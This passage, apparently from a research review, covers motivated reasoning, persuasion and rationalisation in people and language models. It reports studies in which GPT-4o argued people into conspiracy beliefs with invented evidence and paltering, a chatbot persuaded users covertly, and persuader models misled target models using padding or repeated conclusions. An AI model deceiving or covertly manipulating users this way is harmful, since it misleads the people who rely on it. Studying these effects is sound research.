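
Political values affected how people read the tables. People who put equality ahead of employers' freedom to choose were 13 points less likely to recognise that companies with quotas had made less profit. People who thought of themselves as Swedes first, rather than citizens of the world, were 14 points less likely to recognise that crime had fallen in places that took in refugees. Time pressure did not change this bias. Similarly, extra time in the two-response headline experiment did not change people's preference for their own party's news.

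Higher numeracy was associated with less bias on refugees and more bias on quotas. But each table came in only one version, so a group that misread one might have been worse at reading tables in general. To check for this, Strömbäck and colleagues included a neutral table about skin lotion.

These studies give good evidence that people favour interpretations that suit them, but little evidence that able or careful thinkers do so more than others. The idea that they do is still widespread. Alabri (2026), in *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a review of research on health claims, warns that ability can reinforce false beliefs when people use it to defend their identity. In one survey in the review, of 693 Chinese adults, people with more media literacy were better at judging whether health information was credible, but they also relied more on misinformation after it had been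 corrected. That combination would be worrying, but a single survey can't show that media literacy caused the greater reliance on corrected misinformation.

### Sensational news and policy news

The two sides may partly disagree because they have studied different material. The evidence that reflective people are better at spotting false news comes mainly from soft news (sensational or human-interest stories), while the evidence that they are more partisan comes mainly from hard news (arguments about policy). *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation* tested this explanation by having independent raters place headlines from earlier studies on a scale from soft to hard, then analysing the combined data. Two new experiments followed, one in the United States and one in Greece.

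People with higher reflection scores showed more political bias, but only when they judged hard news. Differences in the mix of headlines could therefore explain why Sultan and colleagues found a small increase in partisan leaning among high scorers in their pooled data while other studies found none. In the combined data, high scorers were also better at telling true headlines from false ones in both kinds of news, although the two new experiments did not consistently show this advantage.

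A reflective person could therefore be both more accurate and more partisan about policy. Suppose one reader accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, whichever party the headlines favour. Another accepts 85% of true headlines and 35% of false ones when they favour her side, but only 65% and 15% when they favour the other side. The second reader is better at telling true from false within each group, but she is also 20 percentage points more likely to accept a headline that favours her side, whether it is true or false.

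This explanation can't account for everything, because Stagnaro and colleagues found no extra bias among numerate people even though all five of their topics were about policy. The kind of task may also matter. Readers can work out the answer to a table or the bat-and-ball problem from the information given, but they have to judge a headline about tax policy largely by what they already know. If reflective people also know more arguments for their own side, they would look more partisan even if they reasoned just as honestly as others.

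### Why two people can read a report differently

People may deliberate to check whether a new claim fits with their other beliefs, rather than to defend a conclusion they want to reach. Bago, Rand and Pennycook call this the deliberation-coherence account in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* It predicts that deliberation will make people more accurate if their existing beliefs are accurate, and less accurate if they aren't.

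Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose Anna and Ben read a report that a handgun ban in some city increased crime. Before reading it, Anna thought there was a 20% chance that the ban had increased crime, and Ben thought there was an 80% chance. Neither knows the source. Both think there is a 50% chance that it is reliable, meaning always right, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, meaning right half the time by luck.

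If there were 200 such reports about 200 bans, 100 from reliable sources and 100 from worthless ones, Anna would expect 20 of the reliable sources to report an increase in crime, because she thinks only a fifth of bans increase crime. Ben would expect 80 of them to report an increase. Both would expect 50 of the worthless sources to report one.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief beforehand that the ban increased crime | 20% | 80% |
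| Reports of an increase from reliable sources | 20 | 80 |
| Reports of an increase from worthless sources | 50 | 50 |
| Belief afterwards that the source is reliable | 20 / 70 = 29% | 80 / 130 = 62% |
| Reports of an increase that are true | 20 + 10 = 30 | 80 + 40 = 120 |
| Belief afterwards that the ban increased crime | 30 / 70 = 43% | 120 / 130 = 92% |

(Some of the worthless sources' reports are true by luck. Anna expects this of a fifth of the 50, which is 10, and Ben of four fifths, which is 40.)

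The report makes both Anna and Ben more confident that the ban increased crime, but Anna now trusts the source less than she did at first, and Ben trusts it more. Both followed the same rule and neither wanted a particular answer, though to an onlooker they would seem like typical partisans, each approving of whoever agrees with them.

This makes it hard to identify motivated reasoning from how people rate evidence. Some evidence also suggests that reflective people revise their beliefs more like Anna and Ben do. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's *Bayesian or biased?*, which Bago and colleagues summarise, found that more deliberative people changed their political beliefs less in response to unreliable evidence, but came closer to what Bayes' rule prescribes.

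Bayesian reasoning doesn't justify every error in the handgun experiments. Participants had to say what the table showed, not whether they believed it, and Anna can read a table correctly while doubting the people who produced it. A surprising result does give her a good reason to check her reading, so prior beliefs could explain part of the bias. But when Stagnaro and colleagues took prior beliefs into account, the effect of politics fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Either people leaned towards their group's answer, or the measure of their prior beliefs was too crude to capture what they thought.

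Anna can be reasonable and still be wrong. Her doubts protect her if someone fabricated the report to mislead her, but they lead her to distrust a good source if the report is true. Judging new claims by how well they fit old beliefs is a useful defence against manipulation only for people whose old beliefs are mostly sound, and it can help a manipulator who has already misled someone.

### Deliberating about climate change and conspiracies

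The results of an earlier experiment on climate change by Bago and colleagues closely matched the coherence account. They found that deliberation led people who accepted the scientific consensus to rate information consistent with human-caused warming more favourably, and led sceptics to rate it less favourably. Anna and Ben's opinions of their source diverged in the same way. But people defending their political identity would also respond like this, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

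The conspiracy experiments were a harder test of the coherence account. In the first, 1,028 people read about nine famous events, such as the moon landing and the death of Princess Diana. For each event, they saw either the official account, a conspiracy theory, or a list of supposed flaws in the official account, and said how far they agreed with it. Some answered in the two-response design, with a deadline of 31 to 62 seconds for the first answer, based on how long the text took to read. Because a first answer can anchor the second, Bago and colleagues compared these first answers with the answers of a separate group who responded once, without limits.

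Deliberation did not help people separate official accounts from conspiracy theories. The estimated change was 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.18, and it did not reliably vary with people's general readiness to believe in conspiracies. Most people have probably already heard of these theories and made up their minds, so another minute of thought would change little.

The second experiment tested less familiar conspiracy theories on 1,000 people. One theory claimed that environmental terrorists had blown up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig to turn the public against offshore drilling. Participants read the background at their own pace and then had about 15 seconds for the explanation. This time, deliberation widened the gap between ratings of official accounts and conspiracy theories by 0.16 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.26). Ratings of the conspiracy theories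 fell by about 0.20 and ratings of the official accounts by about 0.04, so people hadn't just become more sceptical of everything.

But the improvement came only from people who already had strong views. Bago and colleagues had asked everyone beforehand how much they agreed that small groups secretly manipulate world events and that powerful people hide important information. Deliberation improved discrimination by 0.50 among the quarter who agreed least and by 0.38 among the quarter who agreed most. The estimates for the two middle quarters, 0.10 and −0.01, were not distinguishable from zero.

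The coherence account correctly predicts the improvement among people who doubt conspiracies. It also predicts that people inclined to believe in them would find a new conspiracy theory more convincing after thinking about it, but they did not. The traditional view that deliberation corrects mistakes does not explain why people in the middle gained nothing.

This pattern may have appeared because the two questions were a poor measure of what people believed about these events. Someone can think that governments hide a lot and still have no opinion on an oil rig. People who agreed with the questions also tended to agree more with the official accounts, so some of them may just have been inclined to say yes. If so, the top quarter included many people who agreed too readily at first and became more selective after deliberating. Bago and colleagues also divided people into quarters only after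 seeing the data, although a further test supported the difference between the extremes and the middle. The pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Deliberation didn't measurably help with the lists of supposed flaws. These said, for example, that someone had sold a lot of BP shares days before the explosion, without saying who was responsible for it. In both experiments, the estimated improvement was 0.06 and could be due to chance. Such a list offers no alternative story to test against the facts, and a reader who doesn't know how often such sales happen can't judge whether this one means anything. Raising doubts may therefore be a safer tactic for a manipulator than telling an elaborate lie.

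### Testing motivated reasoning in models

Language models are trained on a lot of human argument, including partisan argument, so they might have picked up the same habits. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments from 2013 to 2016 on ten models, one reasoning and one ordinary from each of five developers.

The original experiments were designed to change people's goals. In one, people were told before reading about an energy law that they would later have to justify either their party affiliation or their opinion. Expecting to justify their affiliation made them agree more with their party, while expecting to justify their opinion made no difference. In the other experiments, researchers emphasised political conflict over an issue, cast political doubt on scientific findings, or told people that a policy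 would affect them personally.

Pate and colleagues checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support for a policy also raised or lowered the models' support. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if they are in opposite orders, and around 0 if they are unrelated. No model came close to the human pattern. The models' averages ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, and the highest came from a model that answered often enough in only one of the four experiments.

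They also asked the five ordinary models to give their reasoning before answering. The models still didn't resemble people, with averages from −0.02 to 0.21, but their answers became more consistent with each other. Two of the experiments had asked for ratings of the arguments on each side as well as an opinion on the policy. With reasoning, GPT-4o mini's opinions followed its ratings more closely, with tau rising from 0.53 to 0.79 in one experiment and from 0.39 to 0.65 in the other, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for people. Most of the other models improved too, although Qwen2.5 did so in only one experiment.

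Written reasoning seems to have made these models more coherent without making them more partisan. This resembles what the coherence account describes in people, except that the models' opinions came to match the arguments in front of them rather than beliefs they already had. That could be a weakness if a manipulator has chosen the arguments.

The models' failure to reproduce the human pattern is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning than it appears. A model without a party has no affiliation to justify, so telling it to prepare to justify one may have no effect. Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats because earlier research had found that most models lean left, but leaning left is different from belonging to a party. Their measure also covers everything that changed between conditions, including the strength of the arguments, so a model could have shown some motivated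 reasoning and still scored badly. Most of the models were small, and some were years old.

Many models also declined to give an opinion. The researchers excluded four of the five reasoning models from at least two experiments because they answered too rarely. How often models declined depended partly on the motivational instructions, which may therefore have affected whether a model took a position more than which position it took.

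Kahan's design would be a better test of whether reasoning makes models biased than asking for opinions on policy, because opinions have no correct answer. Researchers could swap the column headings without changing the numbers, and see whether a larger thinking budget widens the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results. The original arithmetic would be too easy for recent models, so the evidence would have to be harder to interpret.

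### What a model might have to defend

Assigning a model a persona, by telling it to answer as a particular kind of person, gives it something like an identity. Pate and colleagues mention two papers from 2025 in which personas biased models in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. Dash and colleagues gave models traits such as a political party and a gender, and Cho and colleagues gave them an occupation and a goal in a task that involved summarising legal texts.

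Pate and colleagues also tried personas in the experiment on scientific evidence about fracking and carbon nanotubes. They gave four models the age, race, income, party and other characteristics of people like the original participants. The models' answers changed but still didn't follow the human pattern, with every correlation below 0.24. Pate and colleagues suggest that the choice of persona may matter a lot. The tasks also differed from those in the 2025 papers, so the findings may not conflict.

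Even when a persona does bias a model's answers, it isn't clear that the model is defending a belief. If a model told to answer as a committed conservative misreads a table about gun control as such a person might, it may be doing what the user asked. The bias would count as motivated reasoning only if it persisted when the instructions made clear that accuracy was all that mattered.

A model's knowledge from training is a closer match for a person's prior beliefs. The model can compare a new claim with this knowledge and reject it if it doesn't fit, as Anna did. This is useful when the claim is false. But a model whose training ended before an election might also reason that a true report of the result is a hoax, and longer reasoning could make it more confident in the mistake.

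Safety rules learned in training are more like commitments than beliefs. A model that looks for flaws in every argument for breaking a rule is reasoning towards a fixed conclusion, which we might call motivated reasoning in a person. Developers want some of this, because a clever argument for giving out weapon instructions is more likely to come from an attacker than from someone with a good reason. But the model will also resist the occasional sound argument.

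A model has no obvious counterpart to the social pressure in Kahan's theory, where people risk losing friends if they accept evidence that contradicts their group's view. Training could create a similar bias if it rewarded agreement with a particular side. The model would then favour that side even when it had nothing at stake in its answer.

People also acquire their identities over years, and a stranger can't replace those identities with a sentence, but whoever writes a model's prompt can give it a persona. If personas do bias reasoning, an attacker can supply beliefs along with the request, rather than having to find out what the model already believes and appeal to that.

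## When the manipulator supplies the reasons

A manipulator can also give people new reasons and leave them to do the thinking. Careful listeners should reject the bad reasons, but they may be more convinced by reasons that look good than someone who was barely listening.

### Two routes to persuasion

The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from social psychology, predicts both effects. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) uses "elaboration" to mean how carefully someone thinks about the arguments in a message. Suppose the US Treasury secretary proposes a tax reform. One person works out their own taxes under the reform and lists the pros and cons, while another accepts the proposal because they trust the secretary. The first person takes what is called the central route to persuasion, and the second takes the peripheral route, which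 relies on cues such as the speaker's expertise or good looks.

Most people are somewhere in between. They elaborate more when they want to, for example because the issue affects them, and when they can, which takes some knowledge and freedom from distraction. The more they elaborate, the more the arguments matter and the less the cues do. Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions formed by the central route to last longer and resist counterarguments better. If they are right, a falsehood someone accepted after careful thought will be harder to correct than one accepted out of liking for the speaker.

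In 1976, Petty, Wells and Brock tested how distraction affects persuasion. Students listened to a recorded argument about tuition fees while noting down Xs that flashed on a screen, more quickly for some students than for others. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less persuasive, apparently because it kept students from thinking of objections to the weak arguments and further support for the strong ones. In a later experiment, distraction no longer changed how much the strength of the arguments mattered once people had more time to think about the message.

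So a salesperson should benefit from distracting you when the pitch is poor and from having your full attention when it is polished. A scammer who sets a deadline probably has a story you would doubt if you had more time to think about it.

But researchers in these experiments usually called an argument "strong" if, when they tested it on other people, it produced mostly favourable thoughts in those who considered it carefully. They wrote the arguments themselves, and the evidence in them didn't have to be real, so a strong argument wasn't necessarily sound. The finding that careful thinkers were convinced by strong arguments is therefore not very surprising, and it doesn't show that they would prefer true arguments to false ones.

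Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, add that the experiments did not separate how well an argument supports its claim from how attractive the claim is. "The new exam will double your starting salary" may persuade more people than "the new exam will tidy up the timetable" only because people want a higher salary more than a tidier timetable.

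### Criticisms and replications

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that there is only one route to persuasion. In their view, "she is an expert, so she is probably right" is reasoning from evidence, just like reasoning from a statistic. They say cues such as expertise seemed to work differently from arguments because experimenters usually made the cues short and simple and the arguments long and complicated. If they are right, someone who thinks hard may still rely on a speaker's credentials, so a manipulator with impressive false credentials could fool careful people too.

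Other critics say the model is hard to falsify because it can explain almost any result after the fact, since Petty and Cacioppo hold that the same feature of a message can act as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much people think. Still, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly supported the model.

One classic finding has held up less well. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that the quality of arguments mattered more to people who enjoy thinking. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated the experiment with 2,365 people. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, records that strong arguments were more convincing than weak ones, but the difference was not reliably larger for people who enjoy thinking.

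Luttrell, Petty and Xu then changed the procedure and found the effect again. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) tried the new procedure on 1,219 people at nine sites. The effect appeared but explained only about 2.4% of the remaining variation, compared with 17% in 1983. They could not confirm that the new procedure worked better than the Many Labs one.

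These replications compared people who like thinking with people who don't, and didn't distract anyone, so they don't directly test the 1976 result. But they suggest that the difference between careful and careless listeners is smaller than the early experiments implied.

### An AI that argues for conspiracy theories

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a skilled persuader argues for something that is probably false. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. To take part, they had to rate their confidence that it was true between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it.

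The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the two effects did not differ reliably in size. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the model described "classified documents" and independent laboratory tests that had found metals in the air.

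Large shifts were more common toward the truth, with arguments against a theory moving 16% of people by 40 points or more and arguments for it moving 8% that far. But people rated the arguments of the model that promoted conspiracies higher (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said it gave them more new information. It also increased their trust in AI more. Participants had picked theories they found half-plausible, so this model was partly agreeing with them, which may be why they liked it.

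In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o was just as willing to promote conspiracies. Belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9.

In the first two experiments, after the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its specific claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. The new beliefs were therefore not hard to reverse, at least when the correction came within minutes and the experimenters admitted the deception. Someone misled by a dishonest chatbot at home may never be told about the deception, and by the time a correction arrives they may have repeated the claim to friends or found other material that seems to support it.

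In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points when arguing against a conspiracy, but raised it by only 4.8 when told to argue for one. Part of the difference arose because the model failed to argue properly for the conspiracy in about 15% of these latter conversations. It often started in favour but turned against the conspiracy as it went through the facts, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. For the average to be 4.8, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the other conversations, roughly two thirds of the rise in the second experiment.

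So even a model whose claims were mostly true could mislead people. An AI fact-checker rated the accuracy of its claims at an average of 90 out of 100 when it argued for conspiracies and 91 when it argued against them. In the first experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a conspiracy still raised belief by 13.4 points, about the same as the average. Costello and colleagues call misleading people with true statements "paltering". The instruction to be truthful also asked for logical accuracy, so it may have helped less by removing false claims than by making the model less likely to draw wild conclusions from true ones.

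None of the experiments varied how hard people thought, so they can't show whether more careful participants did better or worse. But participants were misled even though they had explained why they were unsure and could then question the model for up to ten messages, which is more engagement than people give most claims.

### Reasoning well from invented evidence

Suppose Clara thinks there is a 50% chance that planes are secretly spraying chemicals. A chatbot tells her that three laboratories each found unusual levels of aluminium in air samples. Suppose also that a laboratory would find this 80% of the time if the planes were spraying and, because of ordinary pollution, 20% of the time if they weren't.

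All three laboratories would find aluminium 51.2% of the time if the theory were true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.8% of the time if it were false (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The findings are 64 times as likely if the theory is true, so Clara, who started at 50%, should now be 64/65, or about 98%, sure of it. Her reasoning is correct, but if the chatbot made up the laboratories, she has learned nothing about planes and should still be at 50%. A listener who didn't see why three independent findings are so much stronger evidence than one would have ended up closer to 50%.

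Now suppose Clara allows a 10% chance that the chatbot invents all its evidence. A chatbot that did this would report three positive findings whether or not the theory was true. The chance of hearing about three positive findings is then 0.9 × 0.512 + 0.1 = 0.561 if the theory is true, and 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 = 0.107 if it is false. The findings are now only about five times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false.

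| Clara's belief in the theory | After three findings | After ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| If she trusts the chatbot completely | 98% | over 99.9% |
| If she sees a 10% chance that it invents everything | 84% | 66% |

A little suspicion makes a big difference, and it makes ten perfect findings less convincing than three. Even if the theory were true, ten honest tests would all come out positive only about 11% of the time, whereas a liar can produce ten positive results whenever it likes. (This assumes that an honest chatbot would also report the negative results.)

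Paltering gets around even this suspicion. Suppose fifteen real laboratories tested the air and three found aluminium. About three would find it by chance if no planes were spraying, and about twelve would if they were, so the full results are strong evidence against the theory. But the chatbot could describe only the three findings without saying anything false. Clara can't discover the other twelve results by thinking harder about these three. She has to ask someone other than the chatbot how many laboratories tested the air.

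### Many claims at once

Real listeners don't seem to grow more suspicious as a persuader presents more evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In text conversations about British policy questions, they moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

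The AI wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. It also replied almost at once. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it with a coaching tool. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75%.

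Thirteen averages are too few to conclude much from the gap between 89% and 75%, but other results also suggest that accuracy hardly mattered. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

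It is unclear whether this happened because people were thinking too little. Petty and Cacioppo include the number of arguments among the cues that sway people who aren't thinking much, since a long list looks like a strong case. But in an experiment in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), six arguments were more persuasive than two to people who expected to discuss the topic later and so had a reason to think about it. The speaker's likability made no difference to them. Careful listeners may respond to the number of arguments because more arguments are usually better evidence.

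Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, instant replies may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. If so, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the AI's effect should fade faster than that of human persuaders. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Both remaining effects are small and uncertain, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, so there is no sign here that it had persuaded people more superficially.

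AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). Changing your mind about a policy isn't necessarily a mistake, so these figures measure how far people's views moved, not how badly they were fooled.

### Passing remarks and open arguments

All these participants agreed to a conversation that a persuader could steer. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach on 3,160 American voters who used a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation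 with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign's shift was about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation's was about 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots persuade well but seldom get the opportunity. Only 60% of the covert group saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect came from that 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. The covert chatbot could raise the subject at most once per session and usually did so in passing, so even the people it reached heard much less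 argument than those in the open conversation.

The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards. In an earlier test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that viewed it favourably. The effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 three weeks later, which was still well above the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks.

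In this experiment, people who were plainly hearing an argument against their view shifted about ten times as much as people exposed to hidden persuasion. People often assume that hidden persuasion is more dangerous because nobody is on guard against it. Hiding the attempt did avoid scrutiny, but it also left little room for reasons, which seem to have produced most of the shift.

### When a model is the target

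Language models increasingly exchange arguments with each other. In *Reasoning or Rambling*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, then had another model argue to it for a wrong answer. Three of the seven models had a thinking mode that the researchers could turn on or off.

Turning on the target's thinking lowered the persuader's success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its chain of thought. Asking ordinary models to think step by step helped a little too. But sending the chain of thought raised the persuader's success rate by about 21 points on average, so reasoning helped the persuader more than the target.

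Much of that gain did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the persuader's chain of thought with other text, keeping the length the same in the first three replacements below.

| What the persuader sent with its argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own chain of thought | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
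| Its conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's chain of thought on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced about four fifths of the gain from real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion worked better than reasoning did. In the elaboration likelihood model's terms, these targets were following a peripheral cue. The content still had some effect on them, because another model's reasoning made the argument less persuasive, presumably by contradicting it.

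The success of repetition suggests that a model may also give in when a user keeps insisting it is wrong without giving any new reason. However, Zhao and colleagues mostly tested single messages, and a model might respond differently to pressure spread over many turns.

If thinking works in models as it is supposed to work in people, it should weaken the effect of padding more than that of good arguments. Thinking helped more when the persuader sent its chain of thought, which is consistent with this, but there was also more persuasion to prevent in that condition. A better test would compare padding with sound reasoning, once with the target's thinking on and once with it off.

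Like attack success rates alone, these figures don't show whether a model has better judgement or is just more stubborn. Researchers would also need to test whether thinking makes models that start with a wrong answer more likely to accept good arguments for the right one. Zhao and colleagues tested a defensive prompt that told the target model to check an argument's logic and evidence and look for empty rhetoric. The prompt made models harder to mislead, but the researchers acknowledge that it can also stop models from changing their minds when they should.

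These conditions also favoured thinking, because the targets already knew the right answers. They gave in more often on questions of opinion, where they had no fact to check the argument against. A model given a report of three laboratory tests it has never heard of would be in much the same position as Clara. If it can search for the laboratories, it may find that they don't exist. Without a search, it could just as easily use a longer chain of thought to work out how impressive the three results are.

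## How people and models reason their way into breaking rules

Someone who trusts a chatbot's invented laboratory results has got a fact wrong, but people also break rules they understand, and they can usually give a reason afterwards. Rationalisation means giving reasons for a conclusion or act that one chose on other grounds. If people think of the reasons only after the act, that thinking can't have caused it, though it may hide the real cause. But if people need an excuse before they can bring themselves to cheat, extra time to think could help them find one.

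### Defending choices they never made

In *Rationalization in a reasoning task* (1976), Evans and Wason gave separate groups of people different solutions to the same problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and were generally confident in those reasons. This suggests that a confident justification is weak evidence of how someone reached an answer, although these participants knew that their answer had come from somebody else.

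Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, had people explain choices they believed were their own. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once on only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

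Some of the reasons people gave could not have been the real ones, as when someone who had picked the blonde praised dark hair. Others fitted the original choice, as when someone praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Explanations of swapped and real choices were about equally long, detailed, emotional and confident. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) statistically compared the wording of the two kinds of explanation and found very few differences.

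People who had unlimited time to choose a face noticed slightly more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but even when the faces were dissimilar, they immediately noticed no more than 27% of them.

Moral opinions are only somewhat harder to swap. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of them. For example, "forbidden" became "permitted" in a statement about government surveillance of email. Participants read the altered statements aloud with their own ratings and explained their views. They corrected slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Even when people had chosen the most extreme rating, they missed 31% of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

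Someone can invent a reason when the real one is unavailable and still report the real one when they remember it, so experiments that swap people's choices don't show that people always make up their reasons. Some participants may also notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers, then showed them the rejected answer as their choice on 200 occasions. They objected to only 9% of the swaps, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of what had happened, and nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

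Even so, defending a choice can change what people want. Wu cites experiments in which swapping the faces people had chosen affected their later choices, and reversing their political answers shifted their voting intentions. A manipulator may therefore be able to persuade people without supplying any arguments, by leading them to believe they already agree and then asking them to explain why.

### Lenient with their own arguments

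The argumentative theory of reasoning, proposed by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, would explain why people accept such poor reasons from themselves. According to the theory, reasoning evolved so that people could justify themselves, persuade others, and judge other people's attempts to persuade them. Someone arguing a case mostly needs points for their own side. They can start with a weak one and improve it when an unconvinced listener says what is wrong with it. A listener has to be stricter, since accepting a bad argument means being misled. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lenient with their own arguments and strict with those of others.

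To test this, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people judge their own arguments without knowing it. In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and wrote down their reasons. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their answers. On one problem, the researchers misreported each participant's earlier answer and presented the real answer and argument as somebody else's.

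Of those who didn't notice the trick, 56% rejected their own argument. In a second experiment with 174 people, 58% did. They weren't just rejecting everything:

| Own argument, presented as someone else's | Rejected in experiment 1 | Rejected in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| For a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| For the right answer | 41% | 43% |

The second experiment also tested whether writing the arguments improved people's answers. People gave a quick answer, then wrote a justification, and could change the answer as they wrote. They changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Writing reasons did not measurably help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but evaluating the same reasons critically did.

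About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the trick, and Trouche and colleagues left them out of the main results. As Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out, those who noticed tended to have done well on the problems, so some of the others may not have been paying attention. Inattention could explain why people rejected arguments they had written minutes earlier, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

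The improvement in people's answers is less impressive than it looks. Among those who missed the trick, the share of right answers rose from 41% to 62% in one experiment and from 43% to 64% in the other. But they started with five options, and by the end two stood out, one of which was always right, so guessing between those two would produce the right answer 50% of the time.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because participants thought that someone else had written the argument and that they themselves disagreed with its conclusion. Disagreement may matter more than who wrote the argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019), replying to a critic, describe an experiment in which people seemed to evaluate equally strong arguments the same way whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. People may therefore scrutinize a manipulator's argument for something they already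 want as little as they scrutinize their own arguments.

None of this shows why reasoning evolved. People would behave much the same way if they were saving effort by not checking conclusions that already seemed right. The theory also has to account for cases where thinking on one's own helps, such as the second look that made people better at rejecting false headlines. Its supporters could reply that a headline is someone else's claim, and they think reasoning is good at judging other people's claims.

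### Time to resist and time to find an excuse

An excuse could matter before an act as well as after it. *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)* (Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, 2012) describes an experiment in which people chose whether they or someone else would do an unpleasant task, and could toss a coin to decide. Those who said they had tossed the coin avoided the task about 85% of the time. The coin apparently let them look fair while doing what they wanted.

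Shalvi and colleagues proposed that people's first impulse is to cheat when cheating pays, and that time to think restrains them only if they have no excuse. Their participants privately rolled a die under a cup and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5. In one experiment, 72 students rolled three times but were told to report only the first roll. A student who saw a six on the second roll could report it and feel that this wasn't quite a lie. In the other experiment, 72 students rolled only once, so they had no such excuse.

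| | Average report in a hurry | Average report with ample time |
|---|---|---|
| Three rolls, report the first | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| One roll | 4.38 | 3.42 |

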